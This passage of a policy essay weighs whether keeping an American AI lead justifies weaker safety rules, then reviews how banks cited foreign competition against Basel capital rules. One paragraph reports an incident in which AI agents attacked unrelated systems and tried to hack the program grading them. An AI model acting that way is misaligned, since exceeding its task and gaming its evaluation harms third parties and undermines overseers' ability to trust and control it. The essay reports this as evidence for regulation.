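| Chip sales that add 20% to China's computing power: 36 days | 36 days | 116 days |

Someone who expects leads to compound has good reason to oppose long tests that keep developers from using their own new models, and even better reason to oppose the chip sales. If leads do compound, reporting rules would reduce the American lead by about a twelfth as much as the sales would, and by less than that if China catches up by copying.

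## Does leading with fewer rules make a country safer?

The value of a few extra days or months of lead depends on what a lead does for a country's security. Supporters of the race argument expect a lead to bring military power, influence over other countries' rules and early warning of new dangers. Critics reply that a country can be ahead and still suffer a theft, an attack or an accident.

### What a lead can do

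In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, made the military case in The Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They predicted that by 2027 the best AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and that it would complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. They saw a chance for the new administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

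Others expect even more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects their predictions, which include swarms of coordinated drones, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. A country with all of these might have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could dominate every other country.

It is much less clear how a lead of three to seven months would produce dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop developing AI while China continues, but asks why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. *Against racing to AGI* adds that dominance may require a gap of many generations, where, for example, AI at level 30 could defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A small lead could still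 be useful. An intelligence agency with a better hacking model could read a rival's messages until the rival fixed its systems.

A second benefit is influence over standards. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. This is plausible, but a country can also set rules through the size of its market. The EU's privacy law affected app developers around the world, though Europe had few technology giants. A country that leads in AI but has no rules of its own also has little to offer as a standard.

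A lead can also give defenders time. Selected organizations could use Mythos to repair their systems months before any open model matched it. But they got that time because Anthropic did not release Mythos to everyone. If a developer releases a dangerous model to everyone at once, attackers get it as soon as defenders do, however far ahead the country is.

The last benefit is keeping a less scrupulous rival out of first place. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about races, and that this was a reason to want a clear American lead. If the two countries were "neck and neck", he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. A country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down when it finds a problem.

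Safety rules are not the only thing that could shrink such a lead. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that chip smuggling was eroding it and that slow permits could leave data centers short of power (CNAS 2025). Exempting developers from safety tests, as Congress could do, would not ease either problem.

### What a lead cannot prevent

Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe in the near, medium and long term, the three periods Amodei used in his 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, and in the medium term about models that guide small groups through making and spreading a biological weapon. In the long term he fears AGI that nobody can control.

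A lead does little against the first two dangers, because the attacker may be using an American model. It could even make them worse for a while, since the most capable models would be in the United States.

A country could lose its lead if rivals stole its developers' technology. Security specialists rate AI companies on a scale from 1 to 5, where a company at level 5 can withstand the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. *Against racing to AGI* put the companies at levels 2 to 3 in mid-2025 and judged that a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to get them to level 4. If that is still roughly true, a developer that speeds up by neglecting security may also speed up its rivals.

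Loss of control became less hypothetical in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them, in what is known as the Hugging Face incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident itself did little harm. But the agents' behavior is evidence that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within a task.

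A country close to dominance might also be attacked before it got there. Rendall and colleagues think a rival might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to avoid permanent inferiority. They have doubts, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America.

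### Which rules help with which danger

| Danger | Rules that could reduce it | Effect on the American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival steals a model | A duty to secure model weights | Protects it, at some cost in research time |
| Criminals misuse an American model | Tests before release, screening of DNA orders | Tests may delay releases; screening costs developers almost nothing |
| Criminals misuse a foreign model | None that bind only American developers | None |
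| A developer loses control of its system | Audits, incident reports, power to hold a model back | From days to months |
| A rival attacks out of fear | Agreements with the rival | Small if both sides slow down |

A duty to secure model weights is the clearest example of a binding rule that helps a country stay ahead. Suppose it delays developers' research by 10 days but cuts the chance of a theft from 30% to 10%, and a theft would shorten their lead by 120 days. The rule then saves 24 days on average, more than twice the delay. These numbers are invented, and very strict security could delay research by far more than 10 days if it kept researchers from sharing their work. But anyone who wants to drop such a rule to protect the lead first has to compare the delay with the expected loss from theft.

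Some of the most useful rules against criminal misuse apply to laboratory suppliers rather than AI developers. A supplier that checks its orders for dangerous DNA sequences makes it harder for someone to make a biological weapon, whichever country's model they used for instructions.

Loss of control is harder to deal with without slowing developers down. A test can reveal that a model is unsafe, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that this has little value unless somebody can then stop the model's development or release. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests. A developer can stop voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but this is harder for a company that fears being overtaken. That is a reason to give a regulator the power to hold a model back, though this kind of power could delay developers by months.

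Speed also reduces the time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need more capable models to study, so slower development would slow safety research too. Amodei once found this persuasive. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough to make extra time valuable.

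### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

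A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

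s = µ/(en)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A weaker team takes more risk to make up for its lower capability. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. That is just safe enough that the second team would rather let the leader win than take the extra risk needed to beat it.

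Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 1.6/2 = 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If each knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them, 0.4, and the risk is 60%. The stronger team wins in all three cases.

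Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. But adding teams can slightly reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 5% to 4%.

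Knowing a rival's progress is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. AI developers are fairly close to that situation, since they can learn from public tests within days how a competitor's new model compares with theirs.

In the model, when all teams' capabilities are known, a larger gap makes the leader safer. A leader with a capability of 1.9 against a rival's 0.7, for example, could choose total safety and still win. This supports Amodei's argument for a clear lead, and for chip controls that widen it. But the most capable team wins in all these equilibria, just as it would if every team were fully safe, so the teams' cuts in safety only add risk. A rule that held every team to total safety would remove that risk without changing the winner.

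### When only one side has to obey

An American law would not hold every team to the same standard. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens when a rule binds only one team, but we can work it out from their assumptions. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and a rule requires team A to be totally safe. Without the rule, both teams would choose a safety level of 0.5.

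| | A succeeds | B succeeds | Disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Rule binds A, and B adjusts | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| Rule binds A, and B does not adjust | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Rule binds both | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If B adjusts, the rule makes A's own success *more* likely, even though A wins the race less often. B can now win with less risk, so it raises its safety level to about 0.82, and A no longer causes disasters when it wins. If B goes on as before, the rule roughly halves A's chance of success, as supporters of the race argument fear.

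B will adjust only if it believes A is bound. A published law is easier for a rival government to check than a company's promise, which the company can quietly drop. This slightly favors binding rules over voluntary ones, if the rival is paying attention.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster affects every competitor equally, while a cyberattack might hurt one country far more than another. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, so it can't represent how a duty to secure model weights protects a lead.

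*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a bleaker result. When the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. A player that holds back is still exposed to its rival's accident, so fear of an accident isn't enough to stop it from racing. In that situation, a country can't make itself safe by restraint alone and needs an agreement.

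*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models when regulation helps. In the model, unsafe developers move faster than safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, a rule helps only if the chance of a setback falls in a middle range, which is 33% to 78% when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Below that range, the faster progress is worth the setbacks, so a rule does more harm than good. Above it, developers choose safety without a rule.

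In a long race, a rule can do harm by discouraging risks that would have benefited society. The basic model assumes that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control could hurt people everywhere. A developer that wouldn't bear all of the harm has less reason to be careful, which strengthens the argument for a rule. Still, the model gives a reason not to apply the same rule to every AI system, because a strict test suited to a system that can hack banks could be wasteful for one that recommends films.

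### The recent papers against racing

*Against racing to AGI* accepts most of what supporters of racing believe and argues against them on those terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring dominance, that a country's security depends on who dominates, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They then assign payoffs to the choices of two countries, using numbers that only rank the outcomes, and revise those payoffs in three steps.

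| What happens | Racers' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting dominance | With cooperation or deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only this country holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Adding the risks makes a two-sided race worse but doesn't change the choice, because 1 still beats 0. The choice changes only when doubts about dominance make racing alone no better than mutual restraint. With cooperation or deterrence, mutual restraint is clearly better.

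Even in the last column, a country does better by racing if it is sure its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but argue that nobody can be that sure. A country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. The two favor agreements with inspections and penalties. They are less certain about deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, because threatening a missile strike on a data center could escalate to nuclear war.

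Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that self-interest could push countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung helped edit that paper, so their view is not fully independent.

Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" disputes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a "healthy lead" would let America spend some of its time on safety and then negotiate from strength. They object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. The second objection is now somewhat weaker, because the Trump administration reviews new models and has an accord with six companies, though both arrangements are voluntary.

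The lead may also be too short for Aschenbrenner's plan to work. A country that is three to seven months ahead can spend at most that long on safety before its rival catches up. If it gave up its safety margin to get the lead, it may need all of that time to restore it.

### What supporters of racing say now

Some supporters of the race argument haven't changed their position. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) wrote in May that the race is "America's to lose" and that heavy-handed attempts to preserve the lead would probably backfire. It wanted faster innovation and wider adoption of American AI. Its argument is also partly against chip controls, so it conflicts with Amodei's case as much as with the critics'.

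The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between great powers more stable. Better AI might help countries monitor arms agreements and avoid misreading each other in a crisis. This is possible, but only if governments have reliable AI before the crisis.

Amodei has changed his view the most. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory tests and a power to block unsafe releases. By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

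In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a proposed law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and outside evaluators working inside each company. The law would also limit how fast companies let AI improve itself and would pace progress at the frontier. Amodei still supports leading. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", opposes a full pause and wants to keep export controls.

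Leavy (2026) gives the standard reply in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and praises Trump for declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to the plan, but he agrees that an unregulated race could lead to the worst outcomes. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would cost the leader money, but it might also keep competitors from catching up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's plan, which suggests that they didn't see it only as a way to protect Anthropic.

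Leavy's objection has some merit. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but America's current lead is far shorter than that. America could not slow down that much by itself and stay ahead unless strict chip controls held China back far more than they have so far. Amodei's third step, coordination with China, is therefore essential to his plan.

Some signs suggest that coordination is possible. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development at their AI talks in September, though it expected no treaty. Amodei has since praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreed slowdown, but it could help each side check whether the other shares its worries.

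### How likely would a catastrophe have to be?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero should still want developers to guard their model weights, because theft destroys the lead. They also have good reason to support DNA screening and prompt incident reports, which take little time and help against ordinary criminals. The case for long tests, licensing or a slowdown depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is, as does the case for racing.

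*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* finds that people who expect the winner of the AI race to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control largely agree about how fast AI will advance. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the result, which nobody has measured. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such a system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

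Armstrong's payoffs let us calculate how much extra risk a country should accept. If *w* is its chance of winning and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, the expected value of the race to that country is (1 − p) × (1 − e(1 − w)). The table assumes no initial risk of catastrophe and gives the highest added risk at which cutting safety is still worthwhile.

| Enmity (e) | Racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 80% | Dropping a light rule raises it from 60% to 61% |
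| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.6% |

The chances of winning are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than Chinese dominance has a low *e* and should accept very little extra risk. Someone who thinks the two are about equally bad could rationally accept a one-in-four chance of catastrophe for a much better chance of winning. Even that person should keep a light rule if dropping it would add two percentage points to the risk and only one to the chance of winning.

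## How did banks use foreign competition against capital rules?

Decades before AI developers invoked China, bankers warned that strict rules would lose them business to foreign rivals. They made this argument mainly against capital requirements, which set the minimum share of a bank's assets, usually weighted by risk, that it must fund with shareholders' money rather than debt.

### How a capital requirement works

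Suppose a bank has lent out $100. It raised $95 from depositors and other lenders and $5 from its shareholders, and that $5 is its capital, also called equity. If borrowers fail to repay $3, the shareholders lose $3 and the bank can still repay its depositors and other lenders. If borrowers fail to repay $8, the shareholders lose all $5 and the bank is $3 short of what it owes. The bank lends out its shareholders' money along with deposits, so capital isn't cash in a vault.

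Regulators usually give safer assets lower weights. If half of the bank's 100 in loans are mortgages weighted at 50% and half are business loans weighted at 100%, its risk-weighted assets are 75, and its capital of 5 is 6.7% of them. The leverage ratio ignores risk and divides capital by the full 100, which gives 5%. In *Courting Crisis* (2026), Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, writes that risk weights are more precise but easier for banks to exploit. Kress wants regulators to use both measures.

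A bank may want less capital than is good for the country, because the public bears part of its losses. Suppose a bank can make a bet that gains 10 half the time and loses 12 the other half. The bet loses 1 on average. But shareholders who have put in only 5 can't lose more than 5, and the deposit insurance fund or the taxpayer has to cover the other 7.

| | Bank with 5 of capital | Bank with 12 of capital |
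| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders' average result | +2.5 | −1 |
| Public's average result | −3.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The first bank's shareholders gain from the bet, while the second bank's lose. A higher capital requirement therefore makes bad bets less attractive, in addition to covering losses after they happen.

### What more capital costs

Suppose debt costs 4% a year and shareholders expect 10%. For a bank with 100 of assets, replacing 1 of debt with 1 of equity raises the annual cost of funding by 0.06 percentage points. Doubling its equity from 5 to 10 would add 0.3 points.

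That is the cost if shareholders and lenders demand the same returns as before. But a bank with more capital is safer, so they should accept lower returns. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that in an idealized market this effect cancels the extra cost completely. In the example, shareholders would accept 9% once the bank had 6 of capital, and total funding costs would stay at 4.3.

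*The quickly fading memory of why and when bank capital is important* (Berg, Boivin and Geeroms, 2025), a review for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives three reasons why banks in real markets still prefer debt to equity. Companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable income, deposit insurance makes deposits cheap even at a risky bank, and depositors accept low interest because they can use their accounts for payments. The first two advantages come at the public's expense, so when a bank replaces debt with equity, part of its extra cost is money that the public saves.

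### Japan, and the first Basel accord

When Mexico ran out of money to service its foreign debt in 1982, the largest American banks had lent Latin America more than their total capital. Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. They objected that foreign rivals, especially the fast-growing Japanese banks, operated with much less and would undercut them.

Congress responded in 1983 by telling regulators to set capital minimums and to press other governments to strengthen theirs. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, which put pressure on Japan to join, because Japanese banks wanted to do business in New York and London. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, reached a wider agreement that required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

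The fear of foreign competition had led to stricter rules for the competitors. The deal was still a compromise, because it let Japanese banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital. Much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market fell after 1989, and economists partly blame a shortage of bank capital for Japan's stagnation in the 1990s.

### London before and after 2008

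A British law passed in 2000 required the Financial Services Authority to consider the country's competitive position, and politicians praised the regulator's "light touch". New York Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Chuck Schumer warned in a 2007 report that heavy regulation was driving financial business to London.

The next year British taxpayers had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, at a cost of about £45 billion. The authority later acknowledged that political concern for London's competitive position had influenced how it supervised banks. Light supervision can't be the whole explanation, because American banks failed too. Banks in many countries had very little capital. *Global “Level-Playing-Field” Arguments are Invalid* (Admati and Hellwig, 2011) put the equity of major institutions at only 1–3% of their assets.

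After the crisis Parliament dropped the competitiveness duty, but in 2023 it gave regulators a secondary objective to help the British economy, and finance in particular, compete internationally and grow. They may pursue this objective only as far as it is compatible with their main duties, such as keeping banks safe.

### The fight over Basel III

Supervisors agreed on a much stricter standard, Basel III, in 2010 and completed it in stages until 2019. American and European bankers lobbied against it. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, called the rules anti-American in 2011. That spring, according to Admati and Hellwig, an official British commission avoided proposing tougher rules for investment banks because it worried about London's competitiveness.

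European banks argued that a ban on mixing ordinary deposits with investment banking would make them less competitive, and the EU never adopted one. They also had a lot to lose from a plan to limit banks' use of their own risk models. If a bank's model produces unusually low risk estimates for its loans, the bank has lower risk-weighted assets and needs less capital. Supervisors responded with the "output floor", which stops a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets from falling too far below the figure from a standard formula. Berg and colleagues report that American negotiators wanted a floor of 90–100% of the standard figure and Europeans wanted 60–65%. The two sides settled on 72.5%.

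In 2023 American regulators proposed to adopt the last part of Basel III and raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 19%. Opponents warned, among other things, that this would drive financial business abroad. According to Banking Dive, the regulators came up with a plan the following year for a smaller increase of 9%, but neither increase took effect.

### Three governments point at one another

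President Emmanuel Macron used the American delay in 2024 to call for a review of Europe's own rules. "We cannot be the only economic area in the world that applies it," he said of Basel III. A few months later, France, Germany and Italy pressed the European Commission for looser standards. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the final rules to January 2027, and the EU postponed part of its own. Kress's *Basel Endgame* points out that British and European authorities cited American inaction.

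American regulators then cited foreign rules when they proposed to loosen their own. In a March 2026 speech, *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained that an extra requirement for the largest US banks had "increasingly diverged from the international method". She expected the new Basel rules to raise requirements slightly, as in Britain. She was more worried about American lenders that aren't banks than about foreign banks, and she didn't claim that American banks were losing business to foreign ones.

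Britain also gave other reasons for its easing in December 2025. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for the banking system from 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. Its reasons included better measurement of risk and lower systemic importance, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) still describes a resilient financial system as the committee's most important contribution to growth.

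American regulators loosened capital rules in several steps. In November 2025 they finalized a lower leverage requirement for the eight largest banks. The requirement fell from 5% to an average of 3.9% the next April. On March 19, 2026, they proposed new Basel rules, a smaller surcharge for the largest banks and lower requirements for most others. The surcharge is extra capital a bank needs because its failure would endanger the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026) gives these estimates for the biggest banks, including the effect of changes to the annual stress tests, in which officials estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession.

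| Change | Effect on required top-quality capital |
| --- | --- |
| New Basel rules | +1.4% |
| Smaller surcharge | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that needed 10% of its risk-weighted assets would need about 9.5%. Fed staff described the overall reduction as moderate and noted that large banks had more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis.

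Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, was the only one of the Fed's seven governors to vote against the proposals. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, put the total reduction for the eight largest banks, including the leverage change, at 6%, or $60 billion. Kress gives a higher figure of $88 billion for the March proposals and the stress tests. That is hard to reconcile with the official estimates, because Barr equates the 3.8% cut in the surcharge with $33 billion, and at that rate 4.8% would be about $42 billion.

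Barr counted more than 20 important points on which the Basel proposal was weaker than the international agreement. For trading risk, it drops the output floor and turns the standard formula into a ceiling, so a bank whose own model produces a higher figure can use the lower standard one. He feared that other countries would copy this and start a "race to the bottom".

The Fed finalized the stress-test changes on September 30. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected to finalize the Basel rules and the surcharge shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

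### The industry's best case

American banks have a real grievance about shared capital standards. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight largest, calculated before the latest changes that its members needed capital of 11.3% of risk-weighted assets, while large European banks needed 9.9%. US regulators had added a tougher surcharge and a buffer based on stress tests to the Basel minimum. The Forum put the difference at $100 billion and argued that European banks could use their cheaper funding to undercut American ones.

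Sources outside the bank lobby also support the claim that American rules are stricter. Claudia Buch, who heads banking supervision at the European Central Bank, compared requirements for top-quality capital in mid-2024 and found 11.0% for the largest American banks and 10.2% for their European counterparts. Berg and colleagues also conclude that EU rules are looser. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying exactly with the final Basel rules would raise EU banks' required capital by 18.5%, but that its own version would raise it by only 6.4–8.4%. Most EU supervisors had also practiced forbearance, letting banks fall well below their requirements before acting.

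But European banks say they are the ones at a disadvantage, and each side can cite a measure that supports it. Large European banks have more capital than those in the Americas as a share of risk-weighted assets, largely because the European banks' own models assign lower risk weights. They have less capital as a share of all assets, 5.0% compared with 5.8%. EU banks' complaint about paperwork is more justified. Denmark's supervisor counted more than 15,000 pages of EU financial rules, and Berg and colleagues think the EU could simplify them without lowering capital.

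On the assumptions used above, the Forum's gap of 1.4 percentage points adds at most 0.084 percentage points to the cost of an American bank's loan with a 100% risk weight, or $840 a year on $1 million. A big company choosing between two otherwise identical offers might care about that, but it is too little to explain why a bank would lose a whole line of business.

The industry has a stronger argument about competitors that need no banking license. If a capital rule makes mortgages too expensive for banks, mortgage companies with lighter supervision will take over the business and the risk will remain. Bowman points out that mortgage lending has been moving to such companies for 15 years, and blames capital rules for part of this. Kress replies that banks' share of all credit to households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, as the first Basel III rules came in. They can both be right,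 because banks can lose mortgages and gain other loans. Kress would extend regulation to the other lenders if their growth proves dangerous. That remedy is better in principle, but bank regulators sometimes need a new law to do it.

### Why subsidizing a bank's risks gains a country nothing

Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, and Martin Hellwig, then a director at a Max Planck Institute in Bonn, reject the idea of a level playing field. They argue that a country is better off limiting the risks its banks impose on it even if other countries don't do the same. In the example of the bet, a country that forbids it gives up 2.5 of bank profits and saves the public 3.5. If a foreign bank makes the bet instead, the public in that bank's country pays.

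Admati and Hellwig compare this with the 1970s, when governments tightened environmental rules and cut support for coal and steel. The adjustment was painful, but it brought cleaner rivers and less waste of taxpayers' money. They add that the world economy isn't a sporting event where countries compete for medals. A country that exports more financial services will import more of something else. Banks also compete with other industries for talented people, and they suggest that some investment bankers might have achieved more in biotechnology. If banks can afford to hire these people only because the public insures the banks' risks, public support is drawing talent away from industries where it would be more useful.

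They answer the point about unregulated lenders by comparing capital rules to taxes, which governments keep even though some people find loopholes. They also note that regulated banks sponsored the most troublesome unregulated lending before 2008, so supervisors could have reached it through those banks.

The argument is convincing against lowering a requirement that only makes banks pay for risks they impose on others. It doesn't show how high the requirement should be, and Kress admits that estimates of the best level vary too widely to settle the question. The costs of a foreign bank's failure can also spread to other countries, as they did in the 2008 crisis. A country can protect itself from the risks its own banks take by acting alone, but it needs an agreement with other countries to protect itself from the risks their banks take.

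### What happened to lending, growth and profits

Banks have long predicted that higher capital requirements would sharply reduce lending. A survey of studies that Berg and colleagues cite found that in most of them, better-capitalized banks lent slightly more. By one estimate, Basel III would lower economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. European Central Bank researchers found a larger but temporary effect of less than half a percentage point a year from the second to the fourth year. The European Banking Authority estimated a long-run gain of about 0.6% of GDP, because a crisis would become less likely. The 2007–08 crisis cost the euro area about 9% of GDP.

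Fidrmuc and Lind found that official bodies estimate small costs from higher capital requirements, while the banking sector estimates large ones. Academic studies put the cost of one extra percentage point of capital at about 0.2% of GDP. Officials have an interest too, since they wrote the rules, but even the academic figure is small compared with the cost of a crisis.

The timing of higher capital requirements matters more than their average cost. A bank that is short of capital in a recession may meet its requirement by lending less, which deepens the recession. In Denmark, the banks hit hardest by the 2008 crisis cut lending to households the most, and their customers couldn't borrow elsewhere and spent less. It is therefore better to raise requirements in good years, though bankers' complaints about competitiveness may be hardest to resist then because the last crisis seems far away.

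Strict rules don't appear to have made American banks uncompetitive either. Since at least 2015 they have earned higher returns on equity than European banks, as Kress notes. They did so even though more capital usually lowers return on equity. For example, a bank that earns 5% on its assets and pays 4% on its debt has a return on equity of 24% if capital funds 5% of its assets and 14% if capital funds 10%, although its total profit is higher in the second case. America's faster growth and larger capital markets probably helped, so the higher returns don't prove that capital made American banks stronger, but they do show that the extra requirement was too small a burden to cancel the banks' other advantages.

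There is less evidence on what banks do when regulators lower requirements. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares. Kress attributes this to regulators' plans to lower requirements, though high profits may also have contributed. Money returned to shareholders doesn't fund new loans.

Loosening capital rules can also hurt a country's banks abroad. Some European lawmakers have suggested penalizing American banks if the United States doesn't adopt the Basel rules. In an earlier dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr objected that the lower leverage requirement helps the largest banks expand at the expense of community and regional ones.

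### Do countries race to the bottom or the top?

Economists who modeled competition between regulators before 2016 all concluded that countries would set their standards too low. In Hans-Werner Sinn's model, customers can't tell good regulation from bad, so a country gains nothing by regulating well. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's, each regulator weighs its banks' profits against financial stability. A country that tightens its rules sends business to foreign banks, and because no regulator counts that benefit to its neighbor, all of them tighten too little. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks* (Haufler and Maier, 2016) reviews these models and presents one with the opposite result.

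In their model, two identical countries share a market for loans and goods. Each bank has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the business it lends to succeeds. Borrowers can't observe it. If a bank lends an amount *l*, its expected profit is

π = q[R − (1 − k)]l − ρkl − ½bl²

Here *k* is the capital requirement, *R* is what a successful borrower repays per unit of loan, ρ is the cost of a unit of equity, and the last term stands for operating costs that rise with the bank's size. The bank repays its depositors, who provided 1 − *k* of each unit, only if the loan succeeds. If it fails, the deposit insurer pays. Raising *k* therefore increases the bank's expected funding cost in proportion to ρ − *q*, and weak banks suffer most because they were the least likely to repay depositors themselves. A bank can stay in business only if

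q ≥ ρk / (R − 1 + k)

If *R* stays at 1.5 and ρ is 1.1, increasing the requirement from 5% to 10% raises the lowest quality that can survive from 0.10 to about 0.18.

When one country raises its capital requirements, borrowers there know that the remaining banks are better on average, so they will pay more for loans. Its taxpayers cover fewer failures. The neighboring country gains some lending but also gets weaker banks that can now survive there, so its taxpayers bear more risk. Consumers in both countries lose a little because less credit means less output. Since each government ignores the harm to its neighbor, both set requirements *higher* than they would if they decided together.

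This holds when governments care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers. A government that cared only about bank profits would ignore the risk to taxpayers, and the race to the bottom would probably return. Countries may have tightened their rules after 2008 because taxpayers' losses were fresh in politicians' minds, then started loosening them as the memory faded and bank profits gained weight. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it here.

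### Countries that went above Basel III

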